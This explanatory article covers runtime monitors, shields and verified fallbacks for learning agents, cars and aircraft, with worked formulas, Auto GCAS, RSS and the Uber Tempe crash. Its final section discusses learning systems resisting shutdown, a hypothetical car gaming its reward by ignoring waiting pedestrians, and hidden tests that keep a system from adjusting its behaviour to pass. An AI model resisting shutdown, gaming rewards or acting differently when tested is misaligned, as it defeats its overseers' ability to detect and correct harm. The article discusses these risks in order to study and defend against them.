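An agent can also break a duty because of someone else's actions. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), written by two of the supervisor's developers, gives the example of a car that must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. No shield on the car can stop another driver from tailgating, so the car needs a rule for what to do when that happens. In the example, it should slow down to leave more room in front.

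### Penalties instead of blocks

The restraining bolt technique gives the agent extra reward whenever it satisfies a temporal-logic rule. Each rule has its own reward, so the duty and the fallback duty can count separately. But a conditional rule such as "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is also satisfied when there are no pedestrians, so the agent can collect the reward by loitering on an empty road. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found situations in which the agent either ignores the norm or procrastinates, whatever rewards are chosen.

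Their version penalises violations instead. Suppose a car loses 10 points for getting within 10 metres of another vehicle and 5 for failing to slow down when someone is tailgating it. A car with a tailgater loses 10 points if it slows down and 15 if it doesn't, so slowing down is still worthwhile. A car on an empty road scores zero.

Designers had to find suitable penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective, which lets an algorithm calculate how large the penalties must be. Designers can rank the norms and switch each one on or off. The researchers proved that an agent that learns optimal behaviour breaks the norms as little as possible, giving priority to those ranked highest. In one test, an agent had to avoid dangerous areas and, as a higher-ranked norm,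 reach a market by a deadline. It crossed a dangerous area once because there was no other way out of its starting position. Later it took a longer, safe path, although a second crossing would have earned it more reward.

This is probably the strongest recent result on norms for learning agents, but unlike a shield's guarantee, its guarantee applies only to optimal behaviour, which agents in large environments seldom reach. It also offers no protection during training, since the agent learns about a penalty by breaking the norm. A designer could use a shield to prevent collisions and use penalties for the norms that need several levels, so that the agent makes only less serious mistakes while learning.

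The trained agent's policy still needs to be checked, and *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) develops a deontic logic for this purpose. A model checker compares what the agent ought to do with what its policy does, including after a violation. The paper also describes how to modify the policy when the two conflict.

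## Monitors generated from a proof about a physical system

A shield for a learning agent works with a finite set of states and actions. But a car's position and speed change continuously between decisions, so engineers describe its motion with differential equations. They can use those equations to calculate the last moment at which a check must intervene, prove the calculation correct, and have software turn the proof into a monitor.

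### An untrusted controller with a trusted fallback

The basic design is the Simplex architecture, which switches between a high-performance control system and a high-assurance one (Crenshaw, 2008). Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified component stops it from changing any items and checks that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

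Controllers are harder to check than sorting programs, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha instead checks the state the command would lead to. The system carries out the command only if the simple controller could still recover from that state. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the limits the secondary one can handle.

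The switch therefore has to act well before anything goes wrong. When a car travelling at 10 metres per second is one metre from a wall, it is already too late for a fallback that brakes to prevent a crash.

### How much room a car needs

*How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel et al.) calculates this limit for a car approaching a stop sign. The calculation also applies to any other stationary obstacle. The controller runs at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. Each time, it can accelerate the car at rate $A$, brake at rate $B$, or keep the car still if it has already stopped. The controller can't react between runs, so it may accelerate only if the car could accelerate for the full $\varepsilon$ seconds and still stop in time.

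The distance this requires comes from four steps:

1. A car braking from speed $v$ stops after $v/B$ seconds. In that time it travels $\int_0^{v/B}(v-Bt)\,dt = \frac{v^2}{2B}$.
2. If it first accelerates for $\varepsilon$ seconds, it travels $\varepsilon v + \frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2$ and reaches speed $v + A\varepsilon$.
3. Braking from the higher speed takes $\frac{(v+A\varepsilon)^2}{2B} = \frac{v^2}{2B} + \frac{A}{B}\left(\varepsilon v + \frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2\right)$.
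4. Adding the distances from steps 2 and 3 gives the smallest gap $d$ at which the car may accelerate:

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2B} + \left(1+\frac{A}{B}\right)\left(\varepsilon v+\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2\right)$$

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s², and its controller runs every half second. Braking immediately takes $100/8 = 12.5$ metres. The second term adds $1.5 \times (5 + 0.25) = 7.875$ metres, so the car needs a gap of about 20.4 metres before it may accelerate.

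Suppose the gap is only 15 metres. A check that tested whether the car could stop if it braked now would let it accelerate. Half a second later the car would be moving at 11 m/s with 9.75 metres left, but would need 15.1 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s. Adding a fixed safety margin doesn't solve this, because the second term grows with speed and is almost 23 metres at 30 m/s.

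The formula assumes full acceleration, which is stricter than necessary if the controller has chosen a lower acceleration. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses the acceleration the controller chose, and so does *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), which applies the method to a car driven by a neural network. With no acceleration, the car in the example needs only 17.5 metres. The 2016 paper also allows for moving obstacles. A pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s covers almost 5 metres before the car stops, so the car needs a gap of about 25 metres to accelerate.

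### Proving the limit correct

Quesel et al. prove that a car obeying this rule never passes the sign. They use differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. In this logic, $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ is true after every run of the program $\alpha$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle P$ means that $P$ is true after at least one run. The claim about the car is

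$$\mathit{init} \rightarrow [(\mathit{ctrl};\,\mathit{plant})^*]\; d \ge 0$$

Here *init* describes a safe starting position, *ctrl* contains the choices open to the controller, and *plant* contains the equations of motion, which run for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds. The star means *ctrl* and *plant* repeat any number of times.

KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X are theorem provers for this logic. The proof about the car uses the invariant $d \ge v^2/2B$, which means that the car can still stop. Braking preserves the invariant because the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. Accelerating preserves it because the controller has checked the formula first. A stationary car also preserves it because the car stays where it is. The proof treats speed, braking power and reaction time as symbols, so it covers every value they could have. It also covers every controller that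 makes only permitted choices, since the model doesn't specify which of them to pick.

A badly written model can make such a proof worthless. Quesel et al. give the example of a cruise control that must not exceed a set speed. If the equations of motion apply only while the car is at or below that speed, the prover accepts even a controller that always accelerates, because the model rules out higher speeds.

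*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a less obvious modeling error. The model gives the obstacle a new position in every cycle but discards positions closer than the car's shortest braking distance. In effect, the obstacle moves away whenever the car gets too close, so a faulty controller passes verification. A monitor that tested this assumption on the road would not report a problem until the car was too close to stop.

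### Monitors for the model, the controller and the next cycle

Even a sensible model leaves things out. A safety proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method, first published in 2014, for testing the model's adequacy while the system runs.

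They reject two simpler monitors. One would watch the safety condition, but by the time the car has passed the sign it is too late to act. The other would watch the invariant, but once that is false the fallback may no longer work. ModelPlex instead tests whether the latest change in the system is one that the model allows:

$$\langle \mathit{ctrl};\,\mathit{plant}\rangle\,(x = x^+)$$

In this formula, $x$ stands for the measurements before a cycle and $x^+$ for those after it. The formula is true if at least one run of the model leads from $x$ to $x^+$. It would be slow to evaluate in a moving car, so the theorem prover simplifies it beforehand. The prover replaces the differential equations with their solutions and removes everything it can prove in advance, leaving only arithmetic on measured values. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes the runtime check as finishing the proof by plugging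 in concrete measurements.

For a car that has just accelerated, the arithmetic checks that the gap was large enough at the start and that

$$0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon,\qquad v^+ = v + At^+,\qquad d^+ = d - vt^+ - \tfrac{A}{2}(t^+)^2$$

where $t^+$ is the time since the last cycle. Mitsch and Platzer derive three kinds of monitor in this way:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it tests | What it catches in the car |
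|---|---|---|---|
| Model | At the start of each cycle | Whether the last cycle fits the whole model | A late cycle, or a slope that speeds the car up |
| Controller | After a decision, before the car acts on it | Whether the model permits the decision | A command to accelerate with a gap of 15 metres |
| Prediction | At the same point | Whether the decision stays safe for a cycle if the motion deviates within a set limit | A command that is safe only on a perfectly flat road |

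If a monitor fails, a fallback that the proof has already covered takes over. For the car, this means braking.

The prediction monitor is needed because the model monitor reports a deviation only after it has happened. Suppose the car accelerates with a gap of 20.4 metres, and a downhill slope adds as much as 0.5 m/s² to its acceleration. The controller monitor accepts the command. Half a second later the car is going at 11.25 m/s, has 15.1 metres left and needs 15.8 to stop. The prediction monitor accounts for the slope from the start and requires a gap of 21.1 metres.

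Mitsch and Platzer prove a theorem for each monitor. If the system starts safely and the model monitor has passed in every cycle so far, the current state is safe. If the controller monitor passes, the decision conforms to the model and preserves the invariant. If the prediction monitor passes, the invariant holds throughout the next cycle, as long as any deviation stays within the limit. No method could give this last guarantee without a limit, because a system that can deviate by any amount between two measurements can always reach an unsafe state.

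The prediction theorem covers only one cycle. If the slope continues, it also weakens the braking, and the 15.8 metres in the example would no longer be enough. The designers have to allow for this in the original model. Quesel et al. show how to do this with the weakest braking the car can rely on instead of the strongest.

A simulated water tank shows why a system needs more than one monitor. Its controller ran every two seconds. At 4 seconds it chose an inflow that would have overfilled the tank, and the controller monitor replaced the command with one that drained it. From 12 seconds, slightly more water flowed in than the controller had ordered. The controller monitor could not detect this because the order was acceptable. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, early enough for the fallback to keep the level safe, but only because the extra flow was small. *Verified Runtime Validation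 for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that the model guarantees recovery if the fallback starts as a violation begins. A monitor that takes measurements every two seconds can't always detect a violation that soon.

Real measurements never match an equation exactly, so a monitor built from an ideal model would keep triggering the fallback. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include the expected errors in the model, such as a sensor error of up to $u$ or a clock that runs slightly slow. The monitor then accepts any measurement that those errors could have produced. This makes the controller more cautious, because if the reading may be off by a metre, the car has to keep an extra metre of distance.

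KeYmaera X automatically generated controller monitors for four systems, each in under 25 seconds with the faster of its two methods. The monitors contained between 12 and 163 arithmetic and logical operations, which a car's computer can evaluate almost instantly. At the time, the tools were less good at producing model monitors for complicated systems. An older tool's model monitor for a system that controls a car's speed had 19,850 operations, and KeYmaera X did not yet support prediction monitors.

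### Letting a learner choose among verified actions

The proof establishes which actions are safe but not which one is best. In their 2018 paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer leave that choice to a learning agent, a method they call justified speculative control. Before each action, the model monitor checks whether the previous step fit the model. If it did, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. Otherwise, it may choose any action.

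Fulton and Platzer let the agent try actions outside the safe list once the model has turned out to be wrong. They reason that the list comes from a proof about the model, and if the model is wrong, the proof gives no reason to prefer the listed actions.

The main theorem states that if the model has been proved safe and describes the environment accurately, every state the agent reaches while learning is safe, whatever the learning algorithm. With a verified fallback, the guarantee also covers the learned policy. The guarantee no longer applies once the model monitor fails. The agent may then take any action, whereas ModelPlex would more cautiously switch to the fallback. Allowing any action discards information that is still correct. For example, a model that is slightly wrong about a car's brakes still correctly predicts that accelerating towards a wall is dangerous.

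Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing it. They trained one agent with the monitors and one without, and then ran each finished policy from 12,848 starting positions, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. After 100,000 training steps, the results were:

| Agent | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
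|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitored agent did not crash, as the theorem predicts. The paper also concludes that the monitors made learning more efficient, but the figures support this only weakly. The monitored agent followed steadily from more starting positions than the ordinary agent did, but still from less than 4 percent of them, and it lost the other car from nearly all the rest. According to the text, it fell behind less often than the ordinary agent, but in the table it did so more than five times as often. The ordinary agent was also a poor baseline, since it still crashed from about four in five positions after training.

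In a second experiment, the simulator sometimes moved the cars two units closer together, which the model did not allow for. When the chance of this was 5 percent, the monitored agent crashed from between 3 and 7 starting positions, depending on the length of training, while the ordinary agent crashed from more than 10,500. Fulton and Platzer then tried rewarding the agent for returning to situations the model describes. With a 50 percent chance of a disturbance, this cut crashes from 41 to 34. The idea is sensible, but the difference is small. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton et al., 2019) addresses the same weakness by updating the model in ways that preserve the proof.

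### Who checks the monitor's own code

A ModelPlex monitor starts out as a formula that someone has to turn into a program. Mitsch and Platzer call this step straightforward in concept but technically difficult in languages such as C, and they leave it open. One difficulty is that computers round numbers, so if the required gap is 20.375 metres and the true gap is slightly less, an unsafe command could look safe. Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which stores each number as a pair of bounds. The program then accepts "the gap is at least the required distance" only if the lower bound of the gap is at least the upper bound of the distance. Rounding can therefore cause false alarms but can't hide a violation.

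Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, automate the whole route from the model to machine code, with a proof for each stage:

1. KeYmaera X checks the proof that the model is safe.
2. It generates a "sandbox", a program that runs the untrusted controller, tests each decision, and substitutes a safe action if the test fails. The sandbox then reads the sensors and signals an error if the surroundings don't behave as the model assumes.
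3. A second theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, establishes that interval arithmetic gives sound answers about the real numbers in the model.
4. A compiler called CakeML, which its developers verified in a third prover, HOL4, translates the sandbox into machine code.

Bohrer and colleagues use the example of a slow robot in a corridor. It may drive at any speed up to $V$ if the distance ahead is at least $\varepsilon V$, and otherwise it must stop. With a top speed $V$ of 0.5 m/s and a cycle time $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 seconds, it needs at least 10 centimetres ahead of it to keep driving. The model assumes that the robot stops instantly, which is reasonable for a robot this slow but would be dangerous for a car. They ran the resulting program on an ordinary commercial robot. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work put the method on a new mathematical basis to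 make it more robust and cover more kinds of model.

The chain still depends on unverified software. Bohrer and colleagues list the central code of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 (about 12,000 lines), the translation of definitions from one to the other, a hand-written program that reads proofs, and the solver that handles the arithmetic. They reduce their dependence on KeYmaera X by having a separate verified program recheck its proofs. KeYmaera X is also fairly easy to inspect. In *KeYmaera X Tutorial*, Fulton, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) estimate that its correctness depends on 1,652 lines of code, compared with 65,989 for the original KeYmaera.

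Bohrer and colleagues also assume that the untrusted controller can't overwrite the sandbox's memory. Sha requires the same of any Simplex system, and Fred Schneider requires it of security monitors.

Monitors for rules about events also need verification. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) cites a formally verified monitor by Joshua Schneider, David Basin and colleagues for metric first-order temporal logic. This logic can express deadlines and refer to particular people or objects, as in "whenever a patient falls, the robot calls for help for that patient within four minutes".

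### Clocks, sensors and brakes

The guarantee for the car depends on the controller running every half second. If another program delays it for a full second while the car accelerates, the car needs 29 metres instead of 20.4. The model monitor checks the elapsed time, but only when it runs, and by then the car may be unable to stop. Sha therefore lists timeliness as something engineers must verify separately, by showing that the computer always runs the trusted part on schedule. This depends on the computer's operating system and processor.

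Sensor errors can be harder to detect. Suppose the distance sensor always reads two metres too much. The model monitor compares how far the car moved with how far the gap shrank, which it calculates by subtracting one distance reading from the previous one. Both readings are wrong by the same amount, so the difference is correct. The monitor therefore passes every cycle, while the controller lets the car accelerate with two metres too little room. To catch this error, the car needs a second sensor or a landmark at a known distance.

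A sensor may also miss an obstacle. *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X* (2022) describes a rule for a robot with a limited field of view. The robot may steer and accelerate only if it can stop before reaching any obstacle it can see, and before leaving the area that was visible when it made the decision. The rule accounts for obstacles outside the field of view, but not for those inside it that the sensor fails to detect.

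The model monitor cannot check the brakes while the car accelerates, because it only tests what the car is doing. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 35.5 metres of clear road ahead to accelerate safely. The monitor will not detect the error until the car starts to brake, when the fallback is already in use. If the designers assume the worst braking they expect, the car will keep an icy-road distance even in summer. They can instead have the car estimate the road's grip as it drives, but the proof then depends on that estimate.

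## When an emergency override should act: aircraft and cars

An emergency override takes control from a pilot, a driver or a main planner when a crash is close. Formulas like the one for the car and the stop sign give the latest moment at which a fallback still works. The override must act by then to prevent the crash, but if it acts much earlier, it interrupts people who have the situation under control, and they tend to switch it off.

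### The last moment to pull up

Military pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they become disoriented or pass out in a hard turn. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) cites research that such a pilot is incapacitated for a total of 28 seconds.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, recovers the aircraft by itself. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a ground profile built from stored elevation data. According to the US Air Force's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*, the autopilot takes over as soon as the predicted path touches the profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at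 about 5 g until it clears the terrain.

A simplified calculation shows why the system predicts a path instead of watching the altimeter. Suppose a fighter is diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees. Gravity cancels roughly 1 g of the 5-g pull, so about 4 g bends the flight path into an arc of radius $r = v^2/4g \approx 1{,}020$ metres. The aircraft loses

$$r\,(1-\cos 30^\circ) \approx 137 \text{ metres}$$

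before it levels out. If it is upside down and needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 100 metres. In a 10-degree dive the pull costs only 16 metres, and in a 45-degree dive 299. A trigger at a fixed height of 300 metres would be barely enough for the steep dive and would go off constantly in low-level flight.

The designers also had to find out how late an automatic recovery must start for pilots not to consider it premature. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The tests produced a "nuisance budget", which is the time between the point where pilots no longer consider a recovery premature and the last point where a maximum-performance recovery would just clear the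 ground. Earlier projects had measured nuisance by height rather than time.

Pilots also object to a gentle recovery, because they could have waited longer and pulled harder themselves. Altunkaya and Ozkol put both demands into a definition. A recovery is nuisance-free if at least one control is at its limit until the closest approach to the ground, and

$$\min_{t}\,\lvert h(t)-h_{\text{terrain}}(t)\rvert = h_{\text{buffer}}$$

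where $h$ is the aircraft's altitude and $h_{\text{buffer}}$ is a small safety margin. If the aircraft clears the ground by more than the buffer, the system acted too early. If it clears it by less, the system acted too late.

Altunkaya and Ozkol designed a system for a simulated F-16 that avoids the heavy computing of path prediction. It limits how the aircraft may approach the buffer, and adapts the limit to speed, pitch and bank. Another check keeps the system's own commands from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. The system recovered the aircraft from 499 of 500 random dives. Altunkaya and Ozkol credit this to a "formally safety-proven approach", but the conditions for the proof can't have held in every simulation, because one recovery failed.

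### Why avoiding the ground comes last

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions for civil aircraft, explains why avoiding collisions comes last. If the system can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, a recovery maneuver might pull it into the ground, so the system does not intervene. And if the system keeps interrupting normal flying, pilots will turn it off.

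The tradeoff is that the system, by design, does not respond to some hazards. Lyons and colleagues report a target of preventing up to 98 percent of the kinds of accident seen in the past. They interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

The pilot can end a recovery at any time and can switch the system off. In early tests on a research F-16, pilots could override the autopilot with the stick during a recovery, but a 0.3-second input in the wrong direction could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The engineers then removed the pilot's control of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, or cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick.

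Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move toward each other as a recovery approaches. The test pilots liked this, but Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrowheads to judge how low they can go. A pilot who relies on the system this way gives up the margin that made it a last resort.

### Counting saves

According to Air Combat Command, the development programme had flown 103 test flights by autumn 2010, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the system on F-16s with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. AFRL gave that count with its response to the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, which reported in 2020, so the total is probably higher now. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in the first save, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

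Deciding what counts as a save takes judgement, because nobody can observe what the pilot would have done otherwise. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with F-22s, which have a different version of Auto GCAS. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, is sure of only one. Aviation Week reports that the Navy will begin fitting Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and Growlers, so it has evidently found the record good enough.

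### Aircraft that can't pull 5 g

Small civil aircraft climb poorly, and certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so a wings-level recovery has to start much earlier. The VAIL guide's solution is to predict three escape paths: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The override can then wait until the last usable path is about to become impossible. In a valley, the aircraft may still be able to turn away long after it can no longer climb straight out.

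LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, propose a route to certifying such systems in the United States. They measure the trigger by how long the pilot has left to react. In Air Force flight testing, more than 8 seconds is routine, less than 2.5 is high risk, and less than 1.5 requires a trusted automatic recovery. For a disoriented civilian pilot, they consider it acceptable for the system to activate with 4 to 10 seconds left.

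They also distinguish a nuisance activation, which comes early for a predictable reason, from an erroneous one, caused for example by a mistake in the terrain database. An early climb is usually harmless. An erroneous manoeuvre in cloud at low altitude can kill, since the pilot has to work out that the system is wrong before disconnecting it. Their overall measure adds up every way an aircraft with the system could still crash:

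$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{\text{non-preventable}+\text{unresolved}+\text{induced}}{\text{collisions without the system}}$$

Suppose 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system. With it, 20 crash in situations it was never meant to handle, 5 crash despite a recovery attempt, and 2 crash because the system itself created the danger. The ratio of crashes with the system to crashes without it is 0.27, a large improvement. However, the people in the two induced crashes were safe until the override acted. LeClair and colleagues want a stricter limit on induced crashes than on failed rescues. They propose at most one dangerous erroneous activation per 100,000 flight hours in cruise, and one per 10,000 near airports, but accept one failure to clear terrain per 1,000 hours.

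Flight tests alone can't confirm rates this low. The group's own campaign lasted 61.3 hours, and they call for large numbers of randomised simulations.

### A safe distance on the road

A car can't compare its path with a stored map of the terrain, because the obstacles move and their drivers make choices. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) addresses this by specifying what a car must assume about other road users. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns common-sense duties, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas.

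For following another car, RSS assumes that the car in front may brake as hard as possible at any moment. During its response time $\rho$, the rear car might still be accelerating at rate $a$. It then brakes at rate $b$ or harder. If the rear car's speed is $v_r$, the front car's speed is $v_f$, and the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

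Take two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one:

1. During the response time, the rear car travels $10 + 0.375 = 10.4$ metres and reaches 21.5 m/s.
2. It then needs $21.5^2/8 = 57.8$ metres to stop.
3. The front car needs $20^2/16 = 25$ metres.
4. The safe distance is $10.4 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43$ metres.

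The first two steps add up to 68 metres, the distance the stop-sign formula would require with these figures. RSS subtracts the 25 metres because the car in front keeps moving while it brakes.

When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the situation counts as dangerous and the car must make the "proper response", which here means braking at 4 m/s² or more after the response time. This condition triggers an intervention, just as contact between the predicted path and the terrain does. It leaves the planner unrestricted at larger distances, much as a Simplex switch does.

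### What the proofs about RSS assume

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that cars don't collide if all of them respond properly. If only one car does, it may still get hit, but it won't have caused the crash under the model's definition of blame. This guarantee is weaker than "no accidents", but it is probably the strongest one possible for a car in traffic it doesn't control.

Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues extended the proofs in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (2022). The original rules only require a car to avoid collisions, so a car that needs to reach the hard shoulder could satisfy them by braking in its lane. With their logic, engineers can derive conditions under which a sequence of manoeuvres is safe and reaches its goal, and can combine proofs about short manoeuvres into one about the whole sequence.

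These proofs don't determine the constants, which greatly affect the safe distance. In the example, assuming that the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s² cuts the distance from 43 metres to 14. Assuming it can brake at only 2 m/s², as on ice, raises it to 101 metres. Koopman, Osyk and Weast point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that slopes, tyres and road surfaces change these limits, and that allowing for every bad case leaves a car little freedom to drive.

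So somebody has to decide how unlikely a hard stop by the car in front must be before the formula may ignore it. Choosing $b_f$ therefore means choosing an acceptable risk, although $b_f$ looks like a fact about brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that regulators should set the parameters. The theorem holds for whatever values they choose, but it doesn't establish whether passengers and other drivers ought to accept the resulting number of crashes.

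### The second that Uber's software waited

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

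| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her as a stationary "other" object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
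| 1.2 | Software classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and found that steering round was no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Warning sounded and the car began to slow down |
| 0.02 | Safety operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

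The gap between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that the software would brake violently for emergencies that didn't exist, so they added "action suppression", a one-second delay in which the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. If hard braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake hard. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow down gradually, even if braking hard could have reduced the force of the impact.

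At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43 miles per hour and was about 22 metres from her. Braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² takes 26 metres from that speed, so it was too late to stop. But if the brakes had reached that limit at once, the car would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour. A trigger based only on whether a crash is still avoidable doesn't account for this difference. Auto GCAS doesn't need to, because hitting a mountain slightly more slowly rarely saves anyone.

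The operator was supposed to be the backup during the delay but was looking at a phone. The NTSB named that inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the car brake hard to reduce an impact it couldn't avoid. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, made the software retain an object's history when its classification changed, and put a second operator in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Most of that gain came from earlier detection, since removing the delay alone would have gained one second.

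### Planning inside the monitor's limits

Uber reduced false alarms by waiting, which also delayed every real alarm. Another approach is to remove a cause of false alarms before the car chooses its path. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, applies this approach to a car with two computers. A "commander" plans the path, and a simpler "monitor" uses its own sensor data to find free space. A checker rejects any path that leaves that space.

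False alarms arise because the two computers model the car's surroundings differently. If the commander places the edge of a parked van 50 centimetres from the car's path and the monitor places it 10 centimetres inside the path, the checker rejects a safe path. A false alarm can also be dangerous, because if the car responds by braking suddenly, the driver behind may hit it.

The solution is to send the monitor's free space to the commander before planning. The commander plans only within the area that both computers consider free:

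$$\mathit{free}_{\text{merged}}=\mathit{free}_{\text{commander}}\cap\mathit{free}_{\text{monitor}}$$

In the example, the car leaves slightly more room around the van and the checker accepts the path. Merging doesn't make the monitor more lenient. It also can't add space that the commander classifies as blocked, so a faulty monitor can't cause a working commander to choose an unsafe path this way.

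Mehmed and colleagues used k-induction to prove the absence of false alarms. The tool checks that a property holds in every state reachable in the first $k-1$ steps, and that any $k$ consecutive states with the property are followed by another state with the property. They compared the two-computer design with an ideal system that never fails. If the commander and monitor both work correctly, the car follows the ideal path. If only the monitor is faulty, the car follows another accepted path or hands over to a backup. An expert built the model and proof in less than a month, and the computer checked it in seconds.

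The model represents "free space" and "path" as abstract labels with no geometry. It also assumes that only one part fails at a time and that two working computers always give the commander a usable path. On a narrow street with a cautious monitor, the shared free space might contain no path, and the car would stop unnecessarily, as it would after a false alarm, although neither computer had failed.

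The paper leaves missed hazards, the more serious problem in Tempe, to other methods. Merging would have helped there only if a second, independent system had recognised in time that the space ahead wasn't free.

### Is a stop button too late?

The operator in Tempe served as the car's emergency stop and did not act in time. In their 2018 paper *The “big red button” is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz argue more generally against relying on stop buttons. Researchers had proposed ways to keep a learning system from resisting shutdown, for instance by making sure that interruptions don't affect what it learns, or by diverting it into a simulated world when someone presses the button. Arnold and Scheutz grant that these methods may work, but object that somebody must first notice that something is wrong, and by then the system may have done the damage or spent months learning the wrong thing.

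One example is a car that learns to stop recognising pedestrians waiting at junctions, because recognising them slows it down. Its driving might look normal until somebody steps into the road.

They would prefer systems with explicit ethical rules that engineers can verify in advance. For systems that engineers can't inspect, they propose an "ethical core", a layer of software underneath the one that runs the system. It works as follows:

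1. At unpredictable times, the core matches a simulation to what the system's sensors currently report.
2. It copies the whole system and runs the copy in the simulation, while the original carries on working.
3. It gives the copy a situation with a known right answer, such as a healthy person standing near a rescue robot that earns credit for reporting the wounded.
4. If the copy acts properly, the core deletes it. If the copy injures the person so that it can report a casualty, the core shuts down the original too, using a simple controller that first brings the machine to a safe state.

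The original receives no information about the test, so it can't adjust its behaviour to pass. Arnold and Scheutz compare this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests.

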